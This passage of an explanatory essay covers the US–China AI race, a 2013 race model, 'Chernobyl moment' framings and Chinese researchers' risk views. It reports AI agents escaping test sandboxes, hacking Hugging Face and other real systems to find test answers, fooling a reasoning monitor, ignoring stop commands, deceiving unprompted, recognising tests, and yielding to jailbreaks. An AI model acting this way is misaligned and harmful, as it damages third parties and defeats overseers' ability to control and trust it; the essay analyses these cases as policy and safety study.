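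In the model, the follower can only speed up. Rendall and colleagues warn that a real follower with nuclear weapons might risk war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and both powers already treat it as a possible flashpoint. Rendall and colleagues think that, at least for now, policymakers are more likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction than to fight over it. But the danger would grow as the rival's lead became more convincing.

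The lead may not last either. Chan thinks the controls are slowing Chinese training today but have also driven China to build a complete chip industry. He doubts that individual Huawei chips will ever match Nvidia's. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, is more impressed by Chinese progress. He said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that a Chinese food delivery company had trained one of the leading open models entirely on Huawei chips.

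Salib proposes using the threat of trade restrictions to bring China into a mutual deal. This is more promising than either policy alone, because the pressure would end on terms China could accept. It also requires a government willing both to impose controls and to lift them in return for safety. The Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes Washington as now choosing between bargaining with Beijing over the controls and enforcing them strictly. The research firm expects something in between.

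### How well does the model fit AI?

The 2013 model gives the whole prize to the first team to finish, but real markets may also reward later finishers. In Gan's companion paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three companies race under similar illustrative assumptions. The risk falls from 75 to 49 per cent when arriving first matters half as much, and to 12 per cent when it has no effect on who wins the prize. Graylin thinks being first is already worth little, since the top place on benchmarks changes every week or two. That is reasonable for today's products, but less reassuring about recursive self-improvement, where a few weeks' head start might grow.

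The model also ends when the first AI succeeds, so it leaves out the risk that the other country could carry on and cause a disaster of its own. When Gan lets both countries finish, the total risk with a 12-month pause by the leader is 94 per cent instead of 29. If this version is more realistic, a lead protects the world only if the winner can stop everyone else or teach them to be safe.

Safety work doesn't always slow a company down. The company can take computing power for safety research from its customer services and leave capability research alone. Gan finds that raising safety's share of computing power from 5 to 25 per cent in this way cuts the risk from 80 to 57 per cent without slowing the leader. The company loses sales instead. Graylin points out that China has checked more than 700 models before release and that regulation hasn't slowed its developers much. But those checks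 cover propaganda as well as safety, so they are little guide to how much preventing a loss of control would slow developers. Long tests and pauses do take time, and a race puts more pressure on them than on other precautions.

Finally, a disaster in the model ruins every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. This assumption fits a superintelligence that escapes human control better than it fits an accident that shuts down one country's power grid. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes the opposite, that the risk falls only on the developer that ignores safety. If the leader's disaster leaves the follower no worse off than an ordinary defeat would, the follower has less reason to take over a dangerous project. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can then maintain a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.4. Local disasters therefore weaken the pressure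 to race between moderate rivals, but they make no difference between bitter rivals with an enmity of 1.

### Is there a race at all?

Graylin's main objection is that the United States and China aren't in a race, because they have different goals. Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley believe that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world. China's AI Plus plan instead aims to spread good-enough AI through about 70 per cent of industry within four or five years. Chan told Brookings that China is "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning it takes the technology very seriously without treating AGI as the goal. According to Transformer, the AI Plus plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would require.

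Graylin's best evidence is China's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips, which he estimates perform about twice as well as Huawei's. He argues that refusing them makes sense for a government that wants an independent chip industry, but not for one desperate to reach AGI first. The refusal reflects the government's priorities more than the companies', since large Chinese firms were reportedly buying Nvidia's more advanced B300 processors in June despite the US controls.

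Some Americans have an interest in saying that the US is in an AI race with China, and Transformer's history of that claim shows why. Fear of falling behind took hold in 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, says that OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would give Chinese competitors an advantage. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing said it would let China take the lead.

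There may still be a race. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. DeepSeek and Zhipu also say they are pursuing AGI. David Edelman, a former White House official who joined Chan in the Brookings discussion, agreed that "race" is too simple but thought that competition was more deeply built into China's approach than America's. On this evidence, some Chinese companies are trying to reach superintelligence, though the Chinese state isn't sprinting towards it. The 2013 model could apply equally well to a race between companies as to one between countries.

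A race can also do harm even if only one side believes in it. Suppose a leader with a lead of 0.2 thinks its follower has an enmity of 1. The leader will choose a safety level of 0.2 and accept an 80 per cent risk of disaster. If the follower doesn't care who wins, the leader could have been completely safe, so the entire risk comes from its mistake. The follower may then see the leader hurrying, conclude that it faces a hostile rival and start to hurry as well. One of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main arguments in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is that racing increases the chance that opponents will race too.

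Parts of this process are already visible. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had just watched Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, say they would like to slow down but couldn't because China wouldn't. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as a sign of broader American strength, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). Rivals can therefore see a private company's progress as a sign of its government's ambitions. Edelman asked whether American restrictions had strengthened the economic nationalists in Beijing, and added that we may never know.

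Edelman also suspects that in the United States the race is often a justification for policies that people already wanted. Where that is so, correcting the belief wouldn't slow anyone down, and American companies would keep competing with each other anyway. But the belief can weaken the position of people in China who want more caution. In the first line of its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the Trump administration announced a race for global dominance. At a meeting during that month's WAIC in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails, Transformer reports.

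## What would a "Chernobyl moment" for AI be?

In the 2013 race model, a disaster ruins every competitor and ends the race. A Chernobyl moment would be a smaller disaster that most people would survive, and they would then decide what to do about AI.

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. Foreign Affairs' *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) blames a flawed reactor design, a series of operator mistakes and the authorities' bungling of the crisis. The accident released about 400 times as much radiation as the Hiroshima bomb. Estimates of premature deaths range from hundreds to tens of thousands, and an exclusion zone twice the size of London remains largely empty. Soviet officials did not evacuate the nearest town until the following afternoon and admitted the accident publicly only after Sweden detected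 the radiation.

The operators' mistakes carry over to AI most directly, since people set up, test and watch AI systems and will sometimes do it badly. The design flaw also has a counterpart, but it is harder to fix. Soviet engineers could trace the fault and modify other reactors of the same type, some of which ran for decades afterwards. AI developers have no blueprint of a model's behaviour to check, and they can't repair the copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. Concealment carries over only in part. A company has commercial reasons to hide a failure, but it doesn't control the press, and if its model breaks into another organisation, the victim can report it, although an accident in China would be easier to hide.

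### Three meanings of the phrase

The MIT scientist who told Wired that AI doesn't need a Chernobyl moment presumably meant an accident that should be prevented. *Boją się katastrofy AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, reports that researchers on both sides of the Pacific want to prevent one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the case for prevention at a conference in Singapore in May 2026. He wants developers to have to show that their systems are safe enough, as makers of medicines and aircraft must, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing agreed that AI could learn from nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals, and suggested registering AI agents and preventing them from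 copying themselves without control.

Other people speak of a Chernobyl moment almost with hope, because they think it would finally get governments to regulate AI. In February, Russell said the head of a leading AI company had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case for this reason, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* that Russell also accused technology executives that month of playing "Russian roulette" with human survival.

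Gardels, in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, summarises a July podcast in which Russell explained the executive's reasoning. Without such a disaster, the executive expected governments not to intervene until a much larger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe. This is the view of one unnamed person, relayed by someone who wants regulation. But Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, made a similar prediction in November. He expects a "Chernobyl" this year or next, in the form of an AI-powered attack on energy systems that causes long blackouts or brings down the financial system. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, reports that Hinton thinks the world could recover and that leaders "other than Trump" would take notice.

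This hope depends on a disaster large enough to frighten governments but small enough to recover from, and nobody can choose its size. The disaster also has to come early. Most of the people Russell talks to believe that AI will reach the point of loss of control before researchers work out how to control it. If they are right, a late disaster would leave governments little time to act.

The third fear is that a disaster would destroy public trust and ruin the industry. In February Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, compared AI with the airship, which never recovered after the Hindenburg caught fire in 1937. He thinks commercial pressure is driving companies to release tools before they understand the flaws (Sample, 2026, *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'*). The Economist reported that AI executives have the same worry, according to Tangermann's March article,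 *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*.

The Hindenburg fire killed 36 people, far fewer than Chernobyl, but it mattered because the public saw it on film and knew which technology to blame. Tangermann mentions an American strike that killed more than 160 people at an Iranian school early in this year's war. The US military refused to say whether AI had helped plan it. The strike has not done to AI what the Hindenburg did to airships, probably in part because AI's role is uncertain.

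One weakness of the airship comparison is that passengers could cross the Atlantic by ship, and soon by aeroplane, whereas the companies and armies that now rely on AI have no ready substitute.

Russell has used the phrase in all three senses. In Singapore he predicted that after a Chernobyl-scale disaster, people would say "shut it down" and trillions of dollars of investment would be wasted.

### Two Chinese views of the comparison

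Chinese scholars were debating the comparison a year before Wired's article. *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (Weng, 2025) builds a theory of safety limits around the idea of an AI "Chernobyl accident". Weng Chunlu is a doctoral student at the Central Party School in Beijing, which trains Communist Party officials.

Weng objects that scholars treat AI like any other social risk, where officials watch a danger develop and then choose measures against the expected harm. He thinks this neglects the peculiar nature of AI and the effects that continue after the harm occurs. He stresses that people and AI systems reach conclusions so differently that neither can fully follow the other, as when a doctor can't tell why a diagnostic system treats a rare symptom as decisive. He adds that AI can go from perceiving something to acting on it before anyone can intervene, so a small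 error may have irreversible results.

Weng defines a safety threshold as the point beyond which people can no longer control the risks of a particular AI system. A fixed threshold would soon become too strict or too loose. He would therefore have developers keep adjusting it, using data on the system's internal state, its surroundings and past accidents, and justify each change to outside reviewers. Designers should also treat the worst cases as certain rather than unlikely. His proposals include:

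- a physical cut-off that works independently of the software
- a simple offline backup that keeps a city's water and power running
- lifetime liability for developers
- a power for any region that detects an extreme danger to freeze the relevant functions of similar systems worldwide

The cut-off and the backup are sensible engineering and would help against a blackout like the one Hinton expects. The worldwide freeze is far less practical, because it would let each government switch off its rivals' systems, and it couldn't reach downloaded copies of open-weight models. Weng would also put every model that can write code by itself, which now includes all frontier models, in a high-risk class with monthly audits. If designers must treat every worst case as certain, they have no basis for deciding which to prepare for first.

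Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025) that comparing AI to nuclear technology is misleading. They think people group the two together mainly because each stands out from the other technologies of its time, a resemblance that reveals little about how either one works. The comparison also encourages people to see the United States and China as being in a new Cold War, even though their economies depend on each other and many other countries have a part in governing AI. Su and Jia add that some American hawks promote the Cold War comparison to win support for a harder line on China.

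Their strongest point is that AI and nuclear weapons spread differently. A nuclear weapon requires scarce uranium or plutonium and large facilities that inspectors can watch, while AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power, and much of its progress comes from open collaboration. They also argue that neither regulators nor developers can know in advance what danger AI will pose, a condition they call "common ignorance", whereas a nuclear regulator knows what the danger is but may not know where it is. Nuclear-style controls could therefore hold back useful work and still miss the serious risks. They suggest other comparisons, including the internet, electricity and food safety.

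The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Su and Jia mostly criticise comparisons with nuclear weapons and the treaties that limit them, while Weng has in mind an accident at a civilian power station. A government could reject a nuclear-style treaty for AI and still require backup systems. But common ignorance is a serious problem for Weng, because nobody can set a threshold for an unimagined danger.

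The events of 2026 suggest that Su and Jia overstated this ignorance. Experts had warned for decades that a machine might pursue its task in dangerous ways, as Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out. When AI agents did so this year, only the time and place were a surprise, which is closer to Su and Jia's description of nuclear risk.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models, chiefly one built only for internal research, escaped their sealed test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. The break-in didn't improve their scores. Most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed they needed more, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*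 (2026).

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

The case shares two of Chernobyl's causes. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, so the fault may have been in the model before the test began. People also missed warnings. An internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged related activity, but staff decided that the test could continue. The case shows less sign of concealment. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July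 and said so publicly the next day.

Anthropic and Meta soon reported that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and announced three cases on 30 July. In September it added a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed. In all four, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. In the UK AI Security Institute's case, which also involved Claude Mythos 5, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

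| AI system | What it did | Harm disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Broke into Hugging Face and other outside accounts | Theft of credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed | Access to a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | Bulk download of user data and deletion of records |
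| Anthropic research model | Broke into unrelated outside accounts, then stopped | Unauthorised access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Unauthorised access |

At first Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures, in which the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September it revised that account, blaming recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let the model continue. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When staff reran parts of the case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the case because it accepted the model's claim that nothing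 was real.

None of these incidents was a Chernobyl moment, since the companies' reports describe no deaths and no failure of a vital service. The harm was mostly to data and computer security, and small enough for the companies to deal with themselves. Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to hide their actions or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. OpenAI's agents did cooperate without permission, but mostly to get test answers.

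The outcome also depended partly on luck. Anthropic's research model stopped after identifying its target as real, but in most reruns it continued. An agent searching a hospital's network for answers to a test could disrupt patients' care as a side effect.

The break-ins changed how companies run tests more than how governments treat AI. OpenAI called its case a "warning shot", postponed some training and delayed the release of its Astra model. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena. But Chatham House complained that in the week of OpenAI's disclosure, Washington and Beijing were still arguing about who was winning the race. The US government was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. Such a ban would not have affected an American model running in an American data centre. A few sceptics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the incident to advertise the power of its technology.

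### Would a disaster slow the race?

A disaster would probably slow AI in the country where it happened. Americans already distrust the technology. *An AI hate wave is here* (Axios, 2026) cites a May poll in which more than 70 per cent of them thought AI was advancing too quickly, and reports signs that the backlash was starting to slow the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that by September at least 71 per cent opposed a data centre in their area, more than opposed a nuclear plant. A deadly accident that people could clearly trace to AI would give opponents a specific event to rally around.

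An AI disaster could slow development in one country without slowing it in others. After Chernobyl, Italy voted against nuclear power in a referendum and closed its plants, while France kept building reactors. Just Security warned in 2025 that a large AI disaster could leave the United States behind its competitors.

Under the 2013 model's formula, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can maintain a safety level of 0.4 when enmity is 0.5. Suppose a disaster at home halves that lead. If the follower's attitude doesn't change, the safety level falls to 0.2. If the follower now thinks a catastrophe would be twice as bad as it had believed, its enmity halves to 0.25, but the safety level returns only to 0.4. It rises to 0.8 only if the disaster frightens the follower that much and the leader keeps its full lead.

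The effect on the race therefore depends heavily on whether the rival government believes the same thing could happen to it. It may instead blame the other country's carelessness. In 2023 Foreign Affairs presented an AI catastrophe as a likely product of Beijing's haste, yet the models in this year's disclosed break-ins were American. A blackout of the kind Hinton describes might be worse for relations, because he thinks AI could cause one on its own or under human direction. If either government suspected the other, hostility would rise just when both had the most reason to slow down.

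The victim of a disaster may also want more AI rather than less. When Hugging Face was fighting off the July intrusion, safeguards on an AI model it tried to use hindered its defence, so it turned to an open model from China's Z.ai, Fortune (2026) reported. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders everywhere needed broad access to AI. That may well be right for defence, but providing such access would spread powerful models more widely.

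Governments sometimes act before a catastrophe happens. Su and Jia note that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 helped bring about controls on nuclear weapons. The crisis killed very few people, but it frightened the leaders of both superpowers at the same time, and each knew the other was frightened. The break-ins of 2026 had no such effect, partly because they happened inside companies and only one of the two countries disclosed any. Incident hotlines and other ways of sharing news of accidents could help a future near miss alarm both governments before anyone dies.

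## What dangers do Chinese AI researchers describe?

Several of China's best-known AI researchers have described their fears at length and under their own names, unlike the researcher who spoke of the narrowing road. Nothing connects them with Wired's interviews, but their statements show what a Chinese specialist might mean by speed and fog.

Prominent people in China generally avoid contradicting Communist Party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message on instruction, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay about three of these researchers. But they have considerable freedom on subjects where the Party has no settled policy. Most of the essay's sources are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms, and many are speeches to Chinese audiences, so they were probably not meant to reassure foreigners. Some researchers may talk about safety partly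 for prestige. Logogram thinks this is more likely when a person's interest is recent and shallow, so prestige is a poor explanation for Huang Tiejun's interest, since he has written about superhuman machines since 2015.

### Machines that improve themselves

Huang is a professor at Peking University and the chairman of BAAI. In his 2015 article, he saw no fundamental barrier to a machine surpassing the human brain, partly because machines could work without rest, cooperate at any scale and improve themselves recursively. He was mostly hopeful and expected such a "super brain" to be less narrow-minded than people, though he added that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen".

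Six years later, Huang co-wrote a much darker paper with six other researchers. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), published in Chinese, warned that AGI could end in disaster. Another co-author was Gao Wen, the director of the government-funded Peng Cheng Laboratory, who had led a study session on AI for Xi Jinping and the rest of the Politburo in 2018, according to The Wire China. The Wire China describes the paper as influential and as Gao's own warning, but he is listed last of the seven authors, so his share of the reasoning is uncertain.

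The argument starts from the assumption that people can control an early, simple system. Once a system can write the rules for its own development, it may do this far more efficiently than people can, and each improvement speeds up the next. Liu and colleagues borrow the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of human abilities as a landscape, in which higher ground stands for tasks that are harder for computers and a rising sea stands for what computers can already do. The critical point comes when the water reaches the task of designing AI, after which machines take over its development from people.

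The authors see little to worry about while a system is weak. But once it surpasses people and has a human-like consciousness, they say, nobody can be sure that it will keep obeying. Because it can form its own strategies, its good behaviour in early tests would be little guide to whether it stays reliable. They conclude that if AI reaches an intelligence explosion, the default result is certain disaster.

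They would therefore choose an AI's motives before it becomes powerful, but they admit this is difficult. A system whose goal is to keep people smiling might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy. Developers could start from a system with good motives and make it more capable, but the motives might not survive the change. The authors also complained that Chinese universities and companies concentrated on developing AI and paid little attention to AGI safety.

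Much of this comes from *Superintelligence*, a book by Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 race model. Liu and colleagues offer general reasoning and ran no experiments. They call it a reasonable conjecture that a superhuman AI might betray people, which is too weak a premise to show that disaster is certain. Logogram finds parts of the paper confused. For example, Liu and colleagues recommend evolutionary algorithms as a possible way to give AI human values, then concede that reproducing the evolution of those values would be extremely hard.

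The point about early tests has held up best. Today's frontier models show a milder version of the problem, as they increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour to them.

Huang has since distinguished two kinds of danger. Sudden ones, like the first atomic bomb, alert everyone at once. Others, like pollution from chemical fertilisers, build up slowly and are hard to measure. He counts the flood of low-quality AI text among the slow dangers, which might never produce a Chernobyl moment.

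His timetable is slower than the anonymous researcher's image suggests. In 2024 he predicted that in 20 years AI would be able to do anything people can do. Since 2015 he has expected AGI in about 2045, which looks late given how AI progress accelerated in 2026.

Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. By mid-2025 he preferred to speed up defences, arguing that a sharp spear should be met with a stronger shield rather than a blunter spear. He has also called for as much investment in handling the risks as in development, though he doubted this would happen. According to Logogram, his institute has not been a major producer of safety research.

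Huang and Gao's paper described recursive self-improvement as a distant prospect, but by June 2026 it was on the agenda of the model-builders' roundtable at BAAI's conference. The published list of topics doesn't show whether the speakers expected to lose control of self-improving systems, or where they disagreed, so the roundtable is evidence of interest in the subject but not of fear.

### What Zeng Yi and Xue Lan told Bernie Sanders

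At the end of April 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion on Capitol Hill about the dangers of advanced AI. Two of his four guests, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, joined from China. Zeng is the dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue heads the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. Pekingnology published the transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

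When Sanders asked whether scientists who warn of human extinction are exaggerating, Zeng sided with the scientists. He and Xue had signed a statement against building superintelligence, and he said nobody has the evidence or a practical method to keep it safe enough.

In his view, loss of control depends on whether people hand decisions to AI and whether they can tell when and how to intervene. With older systems, a person decided whether and how to use the output, but that is changing. AI may also process information too fast for anyone to spot a danger in time, and its behaviour is hard to interpret. This is similar to the fog in the anonymous researcher's image. Difficulty seeing the danger was not the only problem in the Hugging Face break-in, though, because OpenAI's staff had seen a warning.

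Zeng also told Sanders that misunderstanding today's AI could be enough to cause a catastrophe, even without superintelligence. He said companies encourage people to believe that their systems truly understand things, and sometimes that they are conscious or have emotions. When he told one journalist that AI has no real emotions, the journalist didn't believe him. Zeng presumably fears that people will trust such systems with decisions the systems are unfit to make. He didn't explain how misplaced trust would lead to mass death, but he did say that AI should never decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He had made the same point at the UN Security Council three years earlier.

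Two of his other arguments are less convincing. He suggested that completely safe AI may be impossible, citing Kurt Gödel's and Alan Turing's work on the limits of mathematical proof. Those results rule out a single method for checking every possible program, but engineers can still prove specific properties of particular programs, as they do for some safety-critical software. The greater difficulty with AI is defining "safe" precisely enough to prove it, then checking it in a system with billions of parameters. Zeng's advice to make AI as safe as possible before making it more powerful doesn't depend on this argument.

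He also called AI a mirror. His institute sorted the dangers of AI into 94 classes and found a human counterpart for each. He concluded that AI learns its bad conduct from human data, and predicted that it would eventually reproduce all the bad conduct in that data. He hopes people will become kinder, including to other animals, and so teach AI to be "super altruistic". But the human counterparts don't prove that AI's bad conduct comes from humans. Training that rewards agents for exploiting their surroundings, as OpenAI's sometimes did, could teach bad conduct without any human example, and better data and kinder people would not remove that cause.

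Xue, who studies science and technology policy, spoke mainly about why governments respond so weakly. He described international efforts as fragmented and gave three reasons. The risks are very uncertain, so people may not foresee all of them. Rules change much more slowly than AI does, which he called the "pacing problem". Geopolitics also makes it very hard for the leading AI countries to design safeguards together. Of the named researchers' points, the pacing problem is the closest to the anonymous researcher's image of a car that keeps speeding up, but Xue was talking about regulators, while the anonymous researcher was probably talking about developers.

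### Unreliable agents and misuse

Zhang Bo helped set up Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978. In a 2022 speech at an internet conference in Wuzhen, he said researchers had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines came close to human intelligence. Instead, he said, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary".

He meant that neural networks are hard to control, hard to explain and liable to fail in unfamiliar conditions, which is a milder concern than an AI system that nobody can stop. He wants a "third generation" of AI that combines learning from data with the explicit knowledge of older rule-based systems. He doubts that anyone can ever completely control an intelligent machine, because it needs some freedom and initiative.

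Zhang is also the chief scientist of RealAI, which sells safeguards for AI systems, so he has an incentive to emphasise these flaws. He has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness". Logogram thinks he probably means long-term goals, awareness of its own situation and the ability to plan. If so, his fear doesn't depend on whether a machine can feel anything. The 2021 paper would also be more persuasive if it had used "consciousness" in this sense throughout.

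Experiments have since supported Zhang's complaint about reliability. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), with Zeng as senior author, tested 22 American and Chinese language models against the 94 classes of danger that Zeng described to Sanders. Nearly all the models did well on familiar problems such as hate speech and privacy. They did much worse when they acted as agents, helped with scientific research or controlled robots. In agent tasks, some disregarded human commands to stop and carried on with the task, which the paper calls "goal fixation". In strategic games, models deceived others without being told to.

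A model ignoring a command in a test is more direct evidence about loss of control than anything in the 2021 paper, though the model is not out of control, since the testers can still shut down the program. This year's break-ins show that agents can also overstep their limits on real systems. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have tested whether AI systems can copy themselves without human help, which would also make them harder to stop.

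Tong and colleagues think existing safeguards mostly teach models to avoid forbidden words rather than to consider the consequences of their actions. That would explain why the models do better in conversation than when taking actions. A benchmark can't confirm this explanation, though, because it records a model's behavior but not the reasons for it.

In the same study, the researchers repeated their tests with five kinds of jailbreak. Meta's Llama models had looked robust when asked directly for harmful content, but with jailbreaks they complied several times as often, and in some cases far more often than that. Anthropic's Claude models resisted well and sometimes complied even less often than when asked directly. A model can therefore pass a simple safety test and still be easy for a determined user to misuse.

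In 2022 Zhang dismissed the danger that people would use AI to create weapons and worried more about deepfake fraud. In April 2026 two other Chinese scientists, Ya-Qin Zhang and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, joined Western colleagues in warning of a much greater danger. They said groups with little technical skill could gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

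Zeng co-led a broader attempt to rank the dangers, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November. The writing group sorted the dangers of civilian AI into five kinds and judged the evidence for each kind and the harm it could do.

| Kind of danger | Evidence | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Many incidents, growing quickly; strong for fraud and cyberattacks | Substantial |
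| False information | Fake content keeps spreading, and detection is unreliable | Substantial and reaching more people |
| Failures in critical systems | More high-risk uses, with a rising danger of error and overreliance | Increasing |
| Effects on work, education and thinking | Still emerging | Limited so far, but accumulating |
| Catastrophic and existential risks | Mainly tests of capability and expert judgement | Beginning to appear; potentially severe |

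Evidence of misuse also comes from outside the laboratory. One international database of AI incidents and hazards added about 2,700 records in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than that in the first eight months of 2026. The database relies on media reports, so part of the increase may reflect more press attention. The ranking may already be out of date on hacking. It describes models as not yet able to complete a whole attack on a well-defended target without help, but it was written shortly before the Zero Energy results appeared.

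The last row combines dangers with very different support. A laboratory can test whether a model helps a novice carry out a cyberattack or make a dangerous pathogen, but the fear of losing control of a superintelligence still rests on inference from weaker systems, because no superintelligence exists to test. The World Internet Conference paper accepts that the triggers and likelihood of a catastrophe are uncertain, but recommends caution with any work that could lead to superintelligence until developers have established that it is safe and controllable. This caution is reasonable when the harm could be irreversible. The ranking leaves out military AI, so it doesn't cover the nuclear danger that Zeng raised in Washington.

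### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, has turned the worry about speed into a rule that developers should improve an AI system's safety at the same rate as its capability. He introduced the rule in a speech at the 2024 WAIC and developed it that December with three colleagues in *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one, a system that follows the rule progresses along a 45-degree line, though some deviation is acceptable. Yang, Lu and colleagues call the rule a law, but it is a recommendation. They say that actual development falls far below the line, and they call the result "crippled AI".

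The lower right of the graph, where capability is high and safety is low, contains the "red lines". These mark behaviour that could cause irreversible catastrophe:

- copying or improving itself without human control
- seeking power
- helping to develop weapons
- carrying out cyberattacks
- deceiving people

"Yellow lines" come earlier and act as warnings. A model needs only basic testing until it crosses one, after which it needs stricter safeguards and stronger evidence that it is safe.

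To follow the rule, a laboratory would have to measure safety as regularly as capability and fix any shortfall before moving on. In July 2025, Zhou's laboratory and Concordia AI published a more detailed framework. As a model approaches a yellow line, the developer should add protections and oversight before proceeding. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A model crosses one red line for biology if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread, and the framework names benchmarks to test for this. It is meant as an example for other developers, who are not required to adopt it.

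That same month, the laboratory used the framework to test frontier models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that no model crossed a red line, and none crossed even a yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. These results cover models from mid-2025, and the hacking result would be hard to repeat with the strongest models of late 2026.

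Yang and colleagues also propose three layers of safety techniques. In the first, developers train a model on examples of good answers or remove harmful material from what it has learned. In the second, people can inspect the model's reasoning and correct it. In the third, the model examines its own decisions and considers what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Logogram objects that some of these are research goals rather than working tools. Zhou describes his later SafeWork project as an attempt to "make safe AI" instead of making AI safe afterwards, but Logogram finds no obvious difference between how SafeWork's main model and other models were trained.

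A deeper problem is that capability and safety have no common unit, so the angle of the line depends on how a laboratory measures them. Suppose a new model refuses 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests, up from 99 per cent. Its refusal rate has risen by less than one percentage point, but its failure rate has fallen tenfold. The model could be below the line on one measure and above it on the other, and a developer in a hurry would be tempted to pick the more flattering one. A laboratory that starts far below the line could also improve both at the same rate indefinitely without closing the gap. The yellow and red lines are more useful in practice because they refer to particular abilities that testers can look for.

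The evidence is mixed on whether safety falls behind as capability grows. Tong and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with a version that the company had optimised for long reasoning and found the second less safe on several measures, which they took as support for a trade-off between performance and safety. But one pair of models can't establish a general rule, and developers can improve both if they work on both. In the same study, a newer version of Google's Gemini Flash resisted attacks on basic safety better than its predecessor.

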